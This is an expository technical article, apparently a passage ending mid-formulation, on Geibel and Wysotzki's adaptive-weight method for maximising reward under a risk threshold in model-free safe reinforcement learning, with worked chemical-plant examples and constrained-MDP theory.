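# Combining reward and safety cost under an adaptive weight in model-free reinforcement learning

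## The problem of maximising reward under a safety threshold

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to control a process by trial and error. The agent observes the process, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials, it looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some harm, such as the probability of an accident, below a limit that a user sets. One common approach multiplies the harm by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and has the agent maximise the difference. Since nobody knows the right weight in advance, the learning procedure changes it until the learned behaviour meets the limit. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) describes an early procedure of this type.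 Lagrangian methods, now common in the field, adjust the same weight by a different rule.

Geibel and Wysotzki motivate the problem with a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure exceeds a limit. The plant's yield is the reward. They think it inappropriate to count an explosion as lost yield, at least where it could kill people, so they keep the risk of explosion separate from the reward.

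### States, actions and value

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of such a task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, the probability of each successor state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. In the chemical plant, a state might combine temperature, pressure and the hours left in the batch, an action sets the heating for the next hour, and the reward is the tonnage made in that hour. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Control engineers call the agent the "controller" and the environment the "plant", even when it is not a chemical plant.

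A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for each state. One run of the process from start to end, here one batch, is an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, possibly discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 at γ = 0.99, which is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting is equivalent to assuming that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. If the length of the task is known, γ can be set to 1, and the plant's return is then the tonnage of the batch.

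The value V of a policy is its expected return. The action-value Q(x, u) is the expected return when the agent takes action u in state x and follows the policy afterwards. The action-values of the best policy are enough to control the plant, because the agent can take the action with the highest Q in every state.

The difficulty is that the agent usually does not know the transition probabilities. A model-free method never builds an explicit representation of them, or of the rewards; as the textbook chapter *Model-Free Methods* explains, it estimates the action-values directly. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, does so with one small correction after every step:

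new Q(x, u) = (1 − α) · old Q(x, u) + α · (r + γ · highest Q in x′)

Here x′ is the state that followed, and the learning rate α controls how far one observation moves the estimate. Suppose the agent's estimate for "raise the heating" at the present temperature is 50 tonnes. It raises the heating, makes 4 tonnes in that hour, and arrives in a hotter state whose best action has an estimate of 56. The total estimated from this step is 4 + 56 = 60. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 60 = 51. If raising the heating triggers an emergency shutdown one time in ten, about one update in ten pulls the estimate towards the low yield of a shutdown. The calculation contains no probability term, so the probability of a shutdown affects the estimate only through how often such updates occur.

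### Risk as a second value function

Geibel and Wysotzki define a set of error states, in this case all states in which temperature or pressure has passed its limit. An episode ends when the process enters an error state or, harmlessly, when the batch is complete. The risk ρ of a policy from a given starting state is the probability that the process ever enters an error state under that policy.

A probability does not look like a sum of rewards, but it can take that form. Add one further state to the process, to which it moves after any ending, harmless or not. Charge a cost of 1 for the step out of an error state into this extra state, and a cost of 0 for every other step. An episode with an explosion now has the costs 0, 0, …, 0, 1, and an episode without one has zeros only. Without discounting, the total is therefore 1 or 0, and the expectation of a quantity that takes only these two values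 is the probability of the 1. If the plant explodes in 4 batches out of 100, the average total cost per batch is 0.04, and so is the risk. (The charge falls on the way out of the error state so that an episode which begins in one also has a total cost of 1.)

This lets the agent learn risk from experience exactly as it learns yield, using a second table of estimates and the safety cost instead of the reward. Suppose the estimated risk of raising the heating is 0.10, and the step has a safety cost of 0 but leads to a state where the estimated risk of the agent's next action is 0.30. With α = 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.12.

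The expected cost equals the probability of an explosion only because the cost is not discounted and each episode incurs it at most once. At γ = 0.99, an explosion after 50 steps would count as only 0.61 of an explosion, so a discounted risk understates the real one. If the cost instead counted unsafe hours, a plant that overheats for ten hours in 1 batch out of 100, without exploding, would have an expected cost of 0.1 per batch, although its probability of overheating is only 0.01. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the general inequality that the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits. Limiting the expected count therefore also limits the probability, but it may reject policies that are safe enough.

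Much of the older literature defines risk differently, as the variability of the return or its worst possible outcome. A policy that produces the same yield in every batch and then always causes an explosion has zero variance, even though its risk, measured as the probability of disaster, is 1. A worst-case criterion does not help to choose between policies if every one of them has some small chance of the same disaster.

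### The constrained problem

With value and risk defined, the task is to

maximise V subject to ρ ≤ ω,

where the threshold ω is the largest risk that the user permits. An MDP in which the agent maximises value while one or more expected costs stay within thresholds is a constrained MDP. Where there are several possible starting states, Geibel and Wysotzki average the value over them but require the risk to stay within ω from each one.

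A policy that meets every constraint is feasible, whatever its value. Suppose the plant has three policies: a cautious one with a value of 60 tonnes and a risk of 0.01, a moderate one with 80 tonnes and 0.04, and a hot one with 100 tonnes and 0.20. At ω = 0.05 the cautious and moderate policies are feasible, and the moderate one solves the problem because it has the higher value. Minimising risk would select the cautious policy and give up 20 tonnes for safety that the user did not ask for. At ω = 0.005 none of the three is feasible, so no learning procedure can find a solution among them.

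Constraints on other kinds of cost need more care, because limiting the expected total is different from limiting the probability of a large total. Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, explains the difference with a robot that collects items on battery power and must not run out of energy. Suppose the battery holds 100 units. Under one policy, every run needs 90 units. Under another, four runs in five need 60 units and the fifth needs 150, for an average of 78. Both policies satisfy a limit of 100 on expected use, and the second uses less energy on average, but it strands the robot in one run out of five.

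A designer can enforce a limit on the probability by limiting the expectation, but this constraint can be too strict. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative total with expectation m reaches a level c > 0 with probability at most m/c. Holding expected use to 5 units therefore keeps the probability of needing 100 units or more at or below 0.05. It also rules out a policy that always needs 90 units, even though that policy never reaches 100.

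Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also note that a suitable limit on a robot's cumulative cost can imply a limit on its probability of collision, but that the two limits are not equivalent in general. In Geibel and Wysotzki's setting they are equivalent, because each episode stops at the first failure. Most constrained MDPs in the literature limit an expected cost that does not equal a probability of failure, so a policy that "satisfies the constraint" often does so only on average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint does not bound the cost of each run, and that its experiments can only estimate the expected cost from a finite number of runs.

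### Why a large penalty does not set the risk

A simpler approach drops the threshold and gives the agent a large negative reward for an explosion. This penalty of λ tonnes applies in the fraction ρ of episodes that fail, so the agent maximises V − λρ. The three plant policies then score as follows.

| Policy | V | ρ | V − 100ρ | V − 200ρ | V − 1000ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0.01 | 59 | 58 | 50 |
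| Moderate | 80 | 0.04 | 76 | 72 | 40 |
| Hot | 100 | 0.20 | 80 | 60 | −100 |

With a penalty of 100 tonnes, equal to the hot policy's entire expected yield, the agent still selects the hot policy, and one batch in five explodes. At 1000, it selects the cautious policy and gives up 20 tonnes unnecessarily. With any penalty between 125 and about 667, it selects the moderate policy, but calculating that range requires the values and risks of all three policies, which the agent has yet to learn. Geibel and Wysotzki object that a fixed penalty makes an optimal policy avoid error states in general but leaves the remaining risk unknown. The penalty sets an exchange rate between risk and yield. At λ = 200, one percentage point of risk trades for two tonnes, and how much risk the agent takes depends on the yields and risks of the available policies. The penalty also depends on units, so measuring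 yield in kilograms would change λ from 200 to 200,000, while ω would stay at 0.05.

A penalty can be too small to discourage failure at all. *ROSARL* (2023), a paper on learning safe behaviour from rewards alone, includes an example with a short chain of states in which each ordinary step gives a reward of −1. With a penalty of 1 for the unsafe state, and for one setting of the transition probabilities, the optimal policy always goes to that state, because ending the episode avoids the negative rewards of further steps. With any penalty above 2, it always reaches the goal.

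A fixed penalty is sometimes enough. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves, under its assumptions, that above some critical penalty every optimal policy is safe and solves the constrained problem. The critical penalty depends on the longest time to failure, the rewards and the discount factor, so the designer needs some knowledge of these. The result applies to processes in which the agent can avoid failure altogether, so it does not help a user who accepts a risk of 0.05 because zero risk is impossible.

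The user is left to find the penalty coefficient by trial and error. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that the coefficient sets a trade-off, whereas the user wanted to set a level for the penalised quantity, and that each attempt to correct it may take a full training run. In an example from outside reinforcement learning, a bisection search over the coefficient needed seven runs to train a neural network that keeps half of its parameters. The paper also argues that penalties make accountability harder. Raising the threshold ω from 0.05 to 0.10 visibly relaxes a safety requirement, while lowering the coefficient λ can have the same effect and pass for routine tuning.

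### Two ways to write the weight

Adaptive methods keep the weighted sum and restore the threshold, which now decides when the weight should change. Two notations are in use. Geibel and Wysotzki put the weight ξ on value and maximise ξV − ρ, starting their search at ξ = 0. Lagrangian methods put the multiplier λ on cost and maximise V − λρ. Dividing ξV − ρ by a positive ξ gives V − (1/ξ)ρ, and dividing by a positive number does not change which policy is best, so

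λ = 1/ξ.

The penalty of 200 tonnes corresponds to ξ = 0.005. With this ξ, the cautious, moderate and hot policies score 0.29, 0.36 and 0.30, which are the earlier scores of 58, 72 and 60 divided by 200. A larger ξ favours yield, whereas a larger λ favours safety. The settings ξ = 0, where only risk counts, and λ = 0, where only yield counts, have no finite equivalent on the other scale.

Weighted sums are attractive because, if reward and cost have the same discount factor, a fixed weight turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP that Q-learning or any other standard algorithm can work on. Wachi and colleagues note that the weighted sum of the two value functions is then the value function of a single signal, the weighted sum of reward and cost at each step. If the discount factors differ, this reduction fails, and Geibel and Wysotzki warn that their learning rule may oscillate.

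### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof about such a method covers every process that meets its conditions, but those conditions often include a finite set of states and exact tables of values. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that when neural networks estimate the values, performance cannot be guaranteed in advance, only estimated after training. A constructed example can refute a general claim but establishes little else. Ramirez and colleagues minimise cos x subject to a limit on sin x and prove that no fixed coefficient finds the solution, but this does not show how often real tasks have the same structure. Simulations measure the risk of particular policies in a particular simulator, with sampling error. Geibel and Wysotzki used 1000 test runs per policy in their main comparison, which gives a standard error of about 0.007 at a true risk of 0.05. A policy that never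 failed in 1000 runs could still have a risk of 0.003. Field tests include what the simulator left out, but usually have too few runs to measure a small probability. Mestres and colleagues moved policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they acknowledge that their implementation does not meet all the assumptions of their theorems. Their hardware runs are evidence that the controllers worked on those machines, but much weaker evidence for the bounds in the theorems.

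## The weight search of Geibel and Wysotzki, step by step

The weight search goes back to Geibel's 2001 conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, which posed the problem of maximising value under a limit on risk, with "fatal states" in place of error states. Geibel discounted the value of a policy but not its risk. His algorithm combines the two in a weighted sum and adjusts the weight by a heuristic, without a proof that this finds the best answer.

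The 2005 journal paper keeps this design, and Geibel and Wysotzki still call the algorithm heuristic. Their claim is slightly more modest than before, as the algorithm that "finds good deterministic policies" in the 2001 abstract only "aims at finding" them in the 2005 one. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. Limiting the search to such policies can miss the best one because, as Geibel pointed out in 2006, the best policy in a constrained problem may have to choose between actions at random.

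### The algorithm

The agent keeps two tables. One holds the action-value Q(x, u), here the expected yield if the agent takes action u in state x and then follows its current policy. The other holds the action-risk ρ(x, u), the estimated probability of failure under the same conditions. An inner loop (steps 2 to 5) learns a policy for a fixed weight ξ, and an outer loop changes ξ.

1. Set ξ = 0 and fill both tables with starting estimates.
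2. In the current state x, take an action u. Usually this is the best action by the current estimates, but sometimes the agent tries another one in order to explore. Observe the reward r, the safety cost c and the next state x′.
3. In x′, find the greedy action u\*, which is the action with the highest score ξQ(x′, u) − ρ(x′, u). If two actions have the same score, take the one with the higher Q.
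4. Move both estimates towards the values of u\*, with learning rate α, discount factor γ for reward and discount factor β for risk:

   new Q(x, u) = (1 − α) · old Q(x, u) + α · (r + γ · Q(x′, u\*))

   new ρ(x, u) = (1 − α) · old ρ(x, u) + α · (c + β · ρ(x′, u\*))

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the greedy policy is reasonably stable.
6. Compare the risk of this policy with the threshold ω in every relevant state, that is, every state from which the user requires the limit to hold. If the risk is too high at ξ = 0, stop, because the search has found no feasible policy. If it is too high at a later ξ, stop and return a feasible policy from an earlier round.
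7. Otherwise raise ξ by a small amount ε, keep both tables, set the learning rate back to its high starting value, and return to step 2.

### One transition at three weights

Suppose the operator's agent in the chemical plant raises the heating, makes 4 tonnes in that hour and causes no explosion. Its old estimates for this action were 50 tonnes and a risk of 0.10. The learning rate is 0.1 and both discount factors are 1. In the next, hotter state the agent has three actions, with these estimates and scores:

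| Action in the next state | Q | Action-risk | Score at ξ = 0 | Score at ξ = 0.005 | Score at ξ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the heating | 44 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 2.19 |
| Hold it | 50 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.22 | 2.47 |
| Raise it again | 56 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.02 | 2.50 |

At ξ = 0.005 the greedy action is to hold. The new action-value is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (4 + 50) = 50.4 tonnes, and the new action-risk is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.03) = 0.093. At ξ = 0.05 the greedy action is to raise the heating again, and the same observation gives a value of 51 tonnes and a risk of 0.12. At ξ = 0 the greedy action is to lower the heating, which gives a value of 49.8 tonnes and a risk of 0.091. The estimates differ, even though the plant's behaviour was the same in all three cases, because each update uses the value and risk of the greedy action in the next state.

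Both updates must use the same next action. If the agent updated the first table with the highest yield in the column (56) and the second with the lowest risk (0.01), its estimates for the decision would combine the output of the hottest action with the safety of the coolest one, which no policy can achieve.

The tie-break matters most at ξ = 0, where the score does not include yield. While the plant is cool, all three actions may have an estimated risk of exactly zero, so the score alone would give the agent no reason to prefer a productive action to an idle one. Comparing Q among equally safe actions lets the agent choose the productive one.

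Keeping two tables also answers part of a later criticism. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) object to methods that make an agent cautious by transforming its value estimates, because the distortion hides the true long-term utility of each action. In Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm, the yield estimates stay in tonnes and the risk estimates stay probabilities. The objection still partly applies because Q records the yield under the current, weighted policy, so at a low ξ the table does not show what a less cautious controller would produce. The survey's other worry, that a conservative criterion may make the policy too pessimistic, applies at ξ = 0, and raising ξ is meant to correct this.

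### Raising the weight

The three plant policies from the earlier example illustrate the outer loop. Assume that one decision at the start of a batch commits the plant to the cautious policy (60 tonnes, risk 0.01), the moderate one (80 tonnes, 0.04) or the hot one (100 tonnes, 0.20), and that the risk threshold ω is 0.05. At ξ = 0 the cautious policy is optimal. Its risk is below ω, so a feasible policy exists and the search can continue.

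With steps of ε = 0.001, the search still selects the cautious policy at ξ = 0.001, then the moderate policy from 0.002 to 0.007. At 0.008 the moderate and hot policies tie at 0.60, the search selects the hot one for its higher yield, and the risk rises to 0.20. The search then stops and correctly returns the moderate policy.

With steps of 0.01 instead, the second round would run at ξ = 0.01, where the hot policy already scores 0.80 against 0.76 for the moderate one. The search would stop there and return the cautious policy, 20 tonnes short of what the threshold allows, and the user would have no sign that it had skipped a better one. Smaller steps reduce this risk but require more rounds of learning. The example needs nine, from ξ = 0 to ξ = 0.008. Even arbitrarily small steps can miss a better policy, because some deterministic policies are not optimal at any weight.

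Reusing the tables reduces the work needed in the extra rounds. At the end of a round, the tables describe the yield and risk of the policy just learned, and neither quantity depends on ξ, so the agent can compute scores for the new weight immediately. It could not do this with a single table of weighted scores, because the old ξ would be mixed into every entry. If the tables are exact and the discount factors are equal, the policy that is greedy for the new scores does at least as well under the new weight as the old policy, by a standard result on policy improvement.

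The learning rate shrinks during a round so that the estimates settle. It then has to go back up, because an agent that kept the reduced rate would respond very slowly to a change of policy. At α = 0.001, an estimate needs about 700 updates to move half the distance to a new target.

The same weight applies to all relevant states. Suppose the plant can start a batch cold or warm, and after some increase in ξ the risk is 0.01 from a cold start and 0.06 from a warm one. With ω = 0.05, the warm start's risk is too high and the search stops, even though the average over the two starts is 0.035. This protects batches that start warm, but it also ends the search for batches that start cold, from which the agent might have gained more yield.

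Geibel changed both of these features in 2006. He constrained the average over starting states, which is weaker because a limit can hold on average and still be exceeded from some starts. He also rewrote the weighted signal as ξr + (1 − ξ)c, where ξ lies between 0 and 1 and harm is a negative c. A weight of ξ on the old scale corresponds to ξ/(1 + ξ) on the new one, so 0.005 becomes 0.004975 and 1 becomes 0.5. The old scale has no upper end, but on the new one only reward counts at ξ = 1, so a user can cover the whole range of trade-offs and then pick a suitable policy.

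### Choosing among the feasible policies

In their feed tank experiments, Geibel and Wysotzki selected the feasible policy with the best value. The search raises ξ to give value as much influence as the threshold allows, which suggests returning the feasible policy with the largest ξ instead.

With perfect learning the two rules would agree. Let policy 1 be optimal at weight ξ₁ and policy 2 at a larger weight ξ₂. Each scores at least as well as the other at its own weight:

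ξ₁V₁ − ρ₁ ≥ ξ₁V₂ − ρ₂

ξ₂V₂ − ρ₂ ≥ ξ₂V₁ − ρ₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling the risks gives (ξ₂ − ξ₁)(V₂ − V₁) ≥ 0, so V₂ is at least V₁. The first line then gives ρ₂ − ρ₁ ≥ ξ₁(V₂ − V₁) ≥ 0, so the risk is at least as high too. Neither value nor risk therefore falls as ξ rises. The last feasible policy has the highest value of the feasible ones found so far, and the agent can stop at the first violation because raising ξ further cannot lower the risk.

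The argument requires an optimal policy at each weight. A neural network trained for a limited time only approximates one, so successive rounds can come out better or worse than they should. If the round at ξ = 0.005 produces 80 tonnes and the round at 0.006 produces 76, both within the threshold, then taking the larger weight loses 4 tonnes. Selecting by value avoids this. A poorly trained policy can also exceed the threshold at a weight where a better-trained one would have met it.

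Selection by value can also mislead, because value and risk are both estimates. A policy with a true risk of 0.055 has about a one in four chance of failing in at most 50 of 1000 test runs, and so appearing to meet a threshold of 0.05. If the search produces many candidates near the threshold, the one with the highest value may well be a policy that was lucky in its tests. A fresh set of runs for the chosen policy would expose most such cases.

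### What the weight means as a penalty

With equal discount factors, the agent maximises the value of a single signal, ξr − c at each step, which for positive ξ is equivalent to r − c/ξ. A given ξ therefore has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and adding a reward of −1/ξ on failure. At ξ = 0.005, this added reward is −200 tonnes.

The outer loop searches for the penalty that a designer would otherwise have to guess. It starts by weighting failure infinitely more than yield, then lowers the penalty until the learned policy becomes too risky. Equal steps in ξ change the penalty by unequal amounts. Going from ξ = 0.001 to 0.002 cuts it from 1000 tonnes to 500, while going from 0.007 to 0.008 cuts it only from about 143 to 125. If the interesting changes of policy happen at high penalties, equal steps in ξ are too coarse there.

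The equivalence also explains why the literature has sometimes classed the method with fixed penalties. The 2015 survey by García and Fernández lists it among criteria based on a weighted sum of return and risk, separately from constrained criteria. That classification fits the inner loop but leaves out the threshold ω, which is used only when the outer loop compares the learned risk with it. Lagrangian methods make the same comparison, but they can raise or lower their multiplier, whereas the weight search only lowers the penalty.

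### When learning converges

For a fixed ξ and equal discount factors, the inner loop is Q-learning on the combined reward ξr − c, with the estimate stored in two parts. Geibel and Wysotzki can therefore prove convergence for a finite set of states and actions under the usual Q-learning conditions, which require the agent to keep trying every action in every state and the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace.

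If γ is below 1, discounting keeps all sums finite. Without discounting, the proof also needs conditions on termination. These hold for a plant whose batches always end after a fixed number of hours, but they can fail if the agent can wait forever. Waiting may have zero risk, so it looks ideal at ξ = 0, but the episode never ends and the undiscounted sum of rewards may have no finite value.

The proof shows that the agent learns an optimal policy for a single weight, given unlimited experience. It does not show that the outer loop solves the constrained problem, and in practice the agent compares risk with ω after finite training. The learning rule may oscillate when the discount factors are unequal, and Geibel and Wysotzki offer only conjectures for this case.

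The 2001 combination discounts value but not risk. With γ = 0.9 for yield and ξ = 0.005, a tonne made ten hours into a batch counts as only 0.35 tonnes when judged from the start, but an explosion at that time counts in full. Judged from the start, an explosion at the tenth hour is therefore as bad as losing about 570 tonnes made at that hour. When the tenth hour arrives, the score in that state treats the explosion as only as bad as losing 200 tonnes. The best action in a state thus depends on how long ago the batch began, which the state may not record. If the process can also return to earlier states, the greedy choices in different states depend on one another and may keep changing.

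Geibel and Wysotzki restore the convergence proof by discounting the risk by the same factor as the value. In 2006, Geibel considered only problems with a common discount factor, arguing that applications with unequal factors are relatively rare and very difficult to solve.

The drawback of discounting is that it understates risk, as mentioned earlier, and does so more for late failures than for early ones. At γ = 0.99, a policy that causes an explosion in 8 out of 100 batches, always after 50 steps, has a discounted risk of 0.048. It would pass a check against ω = 0.05 although its true risk is 0.08. Test runs that count explosions without discounting would catch this error.

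They would not correct the agent's preferences. Suppose one policy fails with probability 0.045 after 10 steps and another with probability 0.07 after 60 steps. Their discounted risks are 0.041 and 0.038. At ξ = 0 the agent prefers the second policy, which fails later but more often. A user who tested that policy would find a risk above 0.05 and might conclude that the task has no feasible policy, even though the first one meets the threshold. A discount factor close to 1 makes such reversals less likely. For episodes of limited length, setting both factors to 1 removes the problem.

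None of these results covers a neural network in place of the tables, so in that case the user has no guarantee before training.

### Failures during training

The threshold ω applies to the policy that the search returns, and the agent can exceed it many times during the search. The agent learns the action-risk from observed failures, so it has to enter error states to find out which actions lead to them. Exploration causes further failures, because a random action may be dangerous. The stopping rule adds more, since the search usually ends when the agent learns a policy whose risk is above ω.

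The search can cause many failures. Estimating a risk of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 475 batches, of which about 24 end in an explosion, and the search needs an estimate at every weight. Learning one step at a time is even slower. If all risk estimates start at 0, the first explosion raises only the estimate for the error state. The estimate for the action that led there doesn't rise until the agent takes that action again and reaches the same error state, and the estimates for earlier actions rise only after further visits.

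García and Fernández (2012) make this criticism in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* and provide some evidence for it. They adapted Geibel and Wysotzki's method to continuous actions, started it from a policy that had no failures, and ran it at three fixed weights per task. They did not use the outer loop, so their results show how the agent learns risk, not how well the weight search works. In a simulated helicopter task of 5000 episodes, the agent learned the risk function only at around episode 3000 with ξ = 0 and ξ = 0.01, and crashes fell considerably after that. With ξ = 0.4, performance improved but accidents increased.

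In a business simulation, where failure meant bankruptcy, the same method had the opposite problem, because the agent went bankrupt too rarely in 100 episodes to learn the risk function at any of the three weights. Running more episodes and accepting more failures solves this in a simulator. But each failure in a real plant would be an explosion, so the weight search is hard to justify there unless most of the learning has already taken place in simulation.

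## What theory proves about one constraint: which policies a weight can reach

Even with perfect learning at every weight, the weight search can miss a much better policy that meets the threshold, because it optimizes a weighted sum. To isolate this cause, we assume that each round finds an exactly optimal policy for its weight ξ and that the only constraint limits one expected cost (here the risk ρ). We also assume that value and risk share a discount factor, that every episode begins in the same state, and that there are finitely many states and actions.

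### Policies as points

Each policy corresponds to a point on a plot with risk on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis. A process with 10 states and 3 actions in each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies, which form a finite set of points.

Randomising between policies fills the gaps between their points. Suppose the plant's operator chooses at random before each batch, running policy A with probability p and policy B otherwise. This mixture policy has value pV_A + (1 − p)V_B and risk pρ_A + (1 − p)ρ_B, so its point lies on the straight line between A and B. Mixtures of three policies fill a triangle, and mixtures of all 59,049 fill the smallest convex polygon that contains all their points.

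A policy that chooses its action at random in each state cannot have a point outside this polygon. If it did, a straight line would separate that point from the polygon, so under some weighting of value and risk the policy would score higher than every deterministic policy. That is impossible, because the weighted problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal deterministic policy. The polygon therefore contains exactly the combinations of risk and value that policies can achieve, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, study when a randomised policy splits into deterministic ones in this way in more general processes, including some with infinitely many states.

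### Why a weighted sum selects corners

All points with the same score ξV − ρ lie on a straight line with slope 1/ξ, which is the multiplier λ. Lines with higher scores lie further up and to the left, so maximising the score means sliding the line in that direction until it is about to leave the polygon. At that point, the line touches the polygon either at a single corner or along a whole edge parallel to it.

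At ξ = 0 the line is vertical and touches the polygon at its left end, where risk is lowest. As ξ grows, the line becomes flatter and the point of contact moves from corner to corner along the upper left boundary until it reaches the policy with the highest value. This boundary, called the frontier, gives the highest achievable value at each level of risk. Because the polygon is convex, the frontier flattens towards the right, so each further unit of risk adds less value than the one before.

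A deterministic policy below the frontier is not optimal at any weight. It may still be the best deterministic policy that meets the threshold.

### One-way search, bisection and a bound on the loss

By the earlier argument, neither value nor risk falls as ξ rises. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) prove the counterpart for long-run averages, that neither reward nor cost rises as λ rises.

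The weights that give a feasible policy therefore form an unbroken range starting at ξ = 0. A search can raise ξ in small steps, as Geibel and Wysotzki do, or find the upper end of the range by bisection. In the chemical plant example, the policies are cautious (60 tonnes, risk 0.01), moderate (80 tonnes, 0.04) and hot (100 tonnes, 0.20), the risk threshold ω is 0.05, and the search covers weights from 0 to 0.1. After checking ξ = 0, bisection tests 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125, which all give the hot policy, and then 0.00625, which gives the moderate one. It needs five rounds, compared with nine for steps of 0.001, but three of its rounds train the hot policy, whereas the stepwise search trains it only once. The slower search may be preferable if failures during learning are real explosions.

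The scores also limit how much value a search can have lost. If a policy with value V and risk ρ is optimal at a positive weight ξ, no feasible policy has a value above

V + (ω − ρ)/ξ.

This follows from comparing the two scores at ξ, and it holds even if the optimal policy at ξ breaks the threshold. In the plant example, steps of 0.01 skipped the moderate policy and left the user with 60 tonnes. The rejected hot policy at ξ = 0.01 gives a bound of 100 + (0.05 − 0.20)/0.01 = 85 tonnes, so the user may be missing as much as 25 tonnes. With steps of 0.001, the moderate policy at ξ = 0.007 gives a bound of about 81.4 tonnes, so the user can stop searching. The bound can be too low if the learned policy is not optimal at ξ.

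### The search cannot miss feasibility

At ξ = 0 the agent minimises risk and uses value only to break ties. If any policy has a risk of at most ω, the minimum-risk policy does too, so the first round returns a feasible policy. If the first round fails, no policy can meet the threshold, including randomised ones. With one constraint, an exact search therefore always finds a feasible policy if one exists, though it may not have the highest value among feasible policies. This guarantee can fail when there are several different costs.

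The guarantee also applies when the limit must hold from many starting states. Minimising risk is an ordinary MDP, so a single policy is optimal from every state. If any policy meets the limit from all the starting states, this risk-minimising policy does too.

A search that starts with a finite λ has a slightly weaker guarantee, because ξ = 0 corresponds to an infinite λ. Beutler and Ross prove that a finite λ is enough if some deterministic policy has a cost strictly below the limit. The difference matters when actions are continuous, which their setting allows. Suppose the agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1, with value √a and risk a, and the user permits no risk. For small positive ξ, the best choice is a = ξ²/4, which is above zero, so only ξ = 0 gives a feasible policy.

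### Three actions, one of which no weight selects

In an episode with a single decision and ω = 0.1, the safe action has value 0 and risk 0, the middle action has value 0.4 and risk 0.1, and the risky action has value 1 and risk 0.2. Their scores at several weights are as follows.

| ξ | Safe | Middle | Risky | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 | Safe |
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.10 | Safe |
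| 0.15 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.05 | Safe |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | Safe and risky tie |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | Risky |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | Risky |

The middle action beats the safe one only when ξ is above 0.25 and beats the risky one only when ξ is below about 0.167, so no weight selects it. At ξ = 0.2 the choice switches from the safe action to the risky one, and the risk jumps from 0 to 0.2. The search then stops and returns the safe action, which has a value of 0, however small its steps are.

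The middle action meets the threshold exactly and has a value of 0.4, so it is the best deterministic choice. An even mix of safe and risky has the same risk of 0.1 and a value of 0.5. No policy that meets the threshold can do better, because the safe action at ξ = 0.2 gives the bound 0 + 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

On the plot, the safe and risky actions are the two ends of the frontier, and the straight line between them has a value of 0.5 at a risk of 0.1. The middle action lies below this line. If its value were 0.6, it would be a corner of the frontier, and the search would find it at any weight between about 0.167 and 0.25.

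The search's loss depends on how far apart the corners are. The search returns the last corner whose risk is within ω, so it loses at most the rise in value along the next edge compared with the best randomised policy. In the three-action example, that edge is the whole frontier. In the plant example, the best mix runs the hot policy in one batch out of 16 and the moderate policy in the rest. This yields 81.25 tonnes, only 1.25 more than the moderate policy alone. A process with many states often has many corners close together, but the theory does not guarantee this.

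### Randomising in one state is enough

The best policy under one constraint is either a corner or a point on an edge between two corners. Beutler and Ross prove a similar result for long-run averages. If the constraint can be met, some optimal policy is either deterministic or chooses randomly between two deterministic policies at every step.

Even if the two policies differ in hundreds of states, the agent needs to randomise in at most one of them. Let A and B be the policies at the two ends of the edge, with A's risk within ω and B's above it. Both are optimal at the weight where they tie, so in every state where they differ, both actions are optimal for the weighted problem. We can change A into B one state at a time. Every policy along the way uses only optimal actions, so it is also optimal at this weight, and its point lies on the same edge. The risk starts within ω and ends above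 it, so the change in some single state raises it from within ω to above ω. In that state, the agent can take the new action with some probability and the old one otherwise. As that probability goes from 0 to 1, the point moves continuously along the edge, so at some probability the risk equals ω.

For discounted problems, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proves that an optimal policy needs at most one extra action per constraint compared with a deterministic policy. An agent following such a policy may have to keep choosing at random indefinitely if it keeps returning to the same state. Feinberg and Shwartz show that another optimal policy randomises only in the early steps and then follows a fixed deterministic rule. Under one constraint, this policy needs at most one random choice in any run.

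### The linear program for a known model

If the transition probabilities are known, a standard optimisation method finds the best policy directly, without a search over weights. The unknowns are numbers d(x, u), one for each state x and action u. Each is the expected number of times that the agent takes action u in state x during an episode, with later times discounted by γ. Together these numbers form the occupancy measure of a policy. The linear program is:

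maximise the sum of r(x, u) · d(x, u) over all x and u, subject to

1. for every state x: the sum of d(x, u) over u = start(x) + γ · the sum of P(x | x′, u′) · d(x′, u′) over x′ and u′
2. the sum of c(x, u) · d(x, u) over all x and u ≤ ω
3. d(x, u) ≥ 0 for every x and u.

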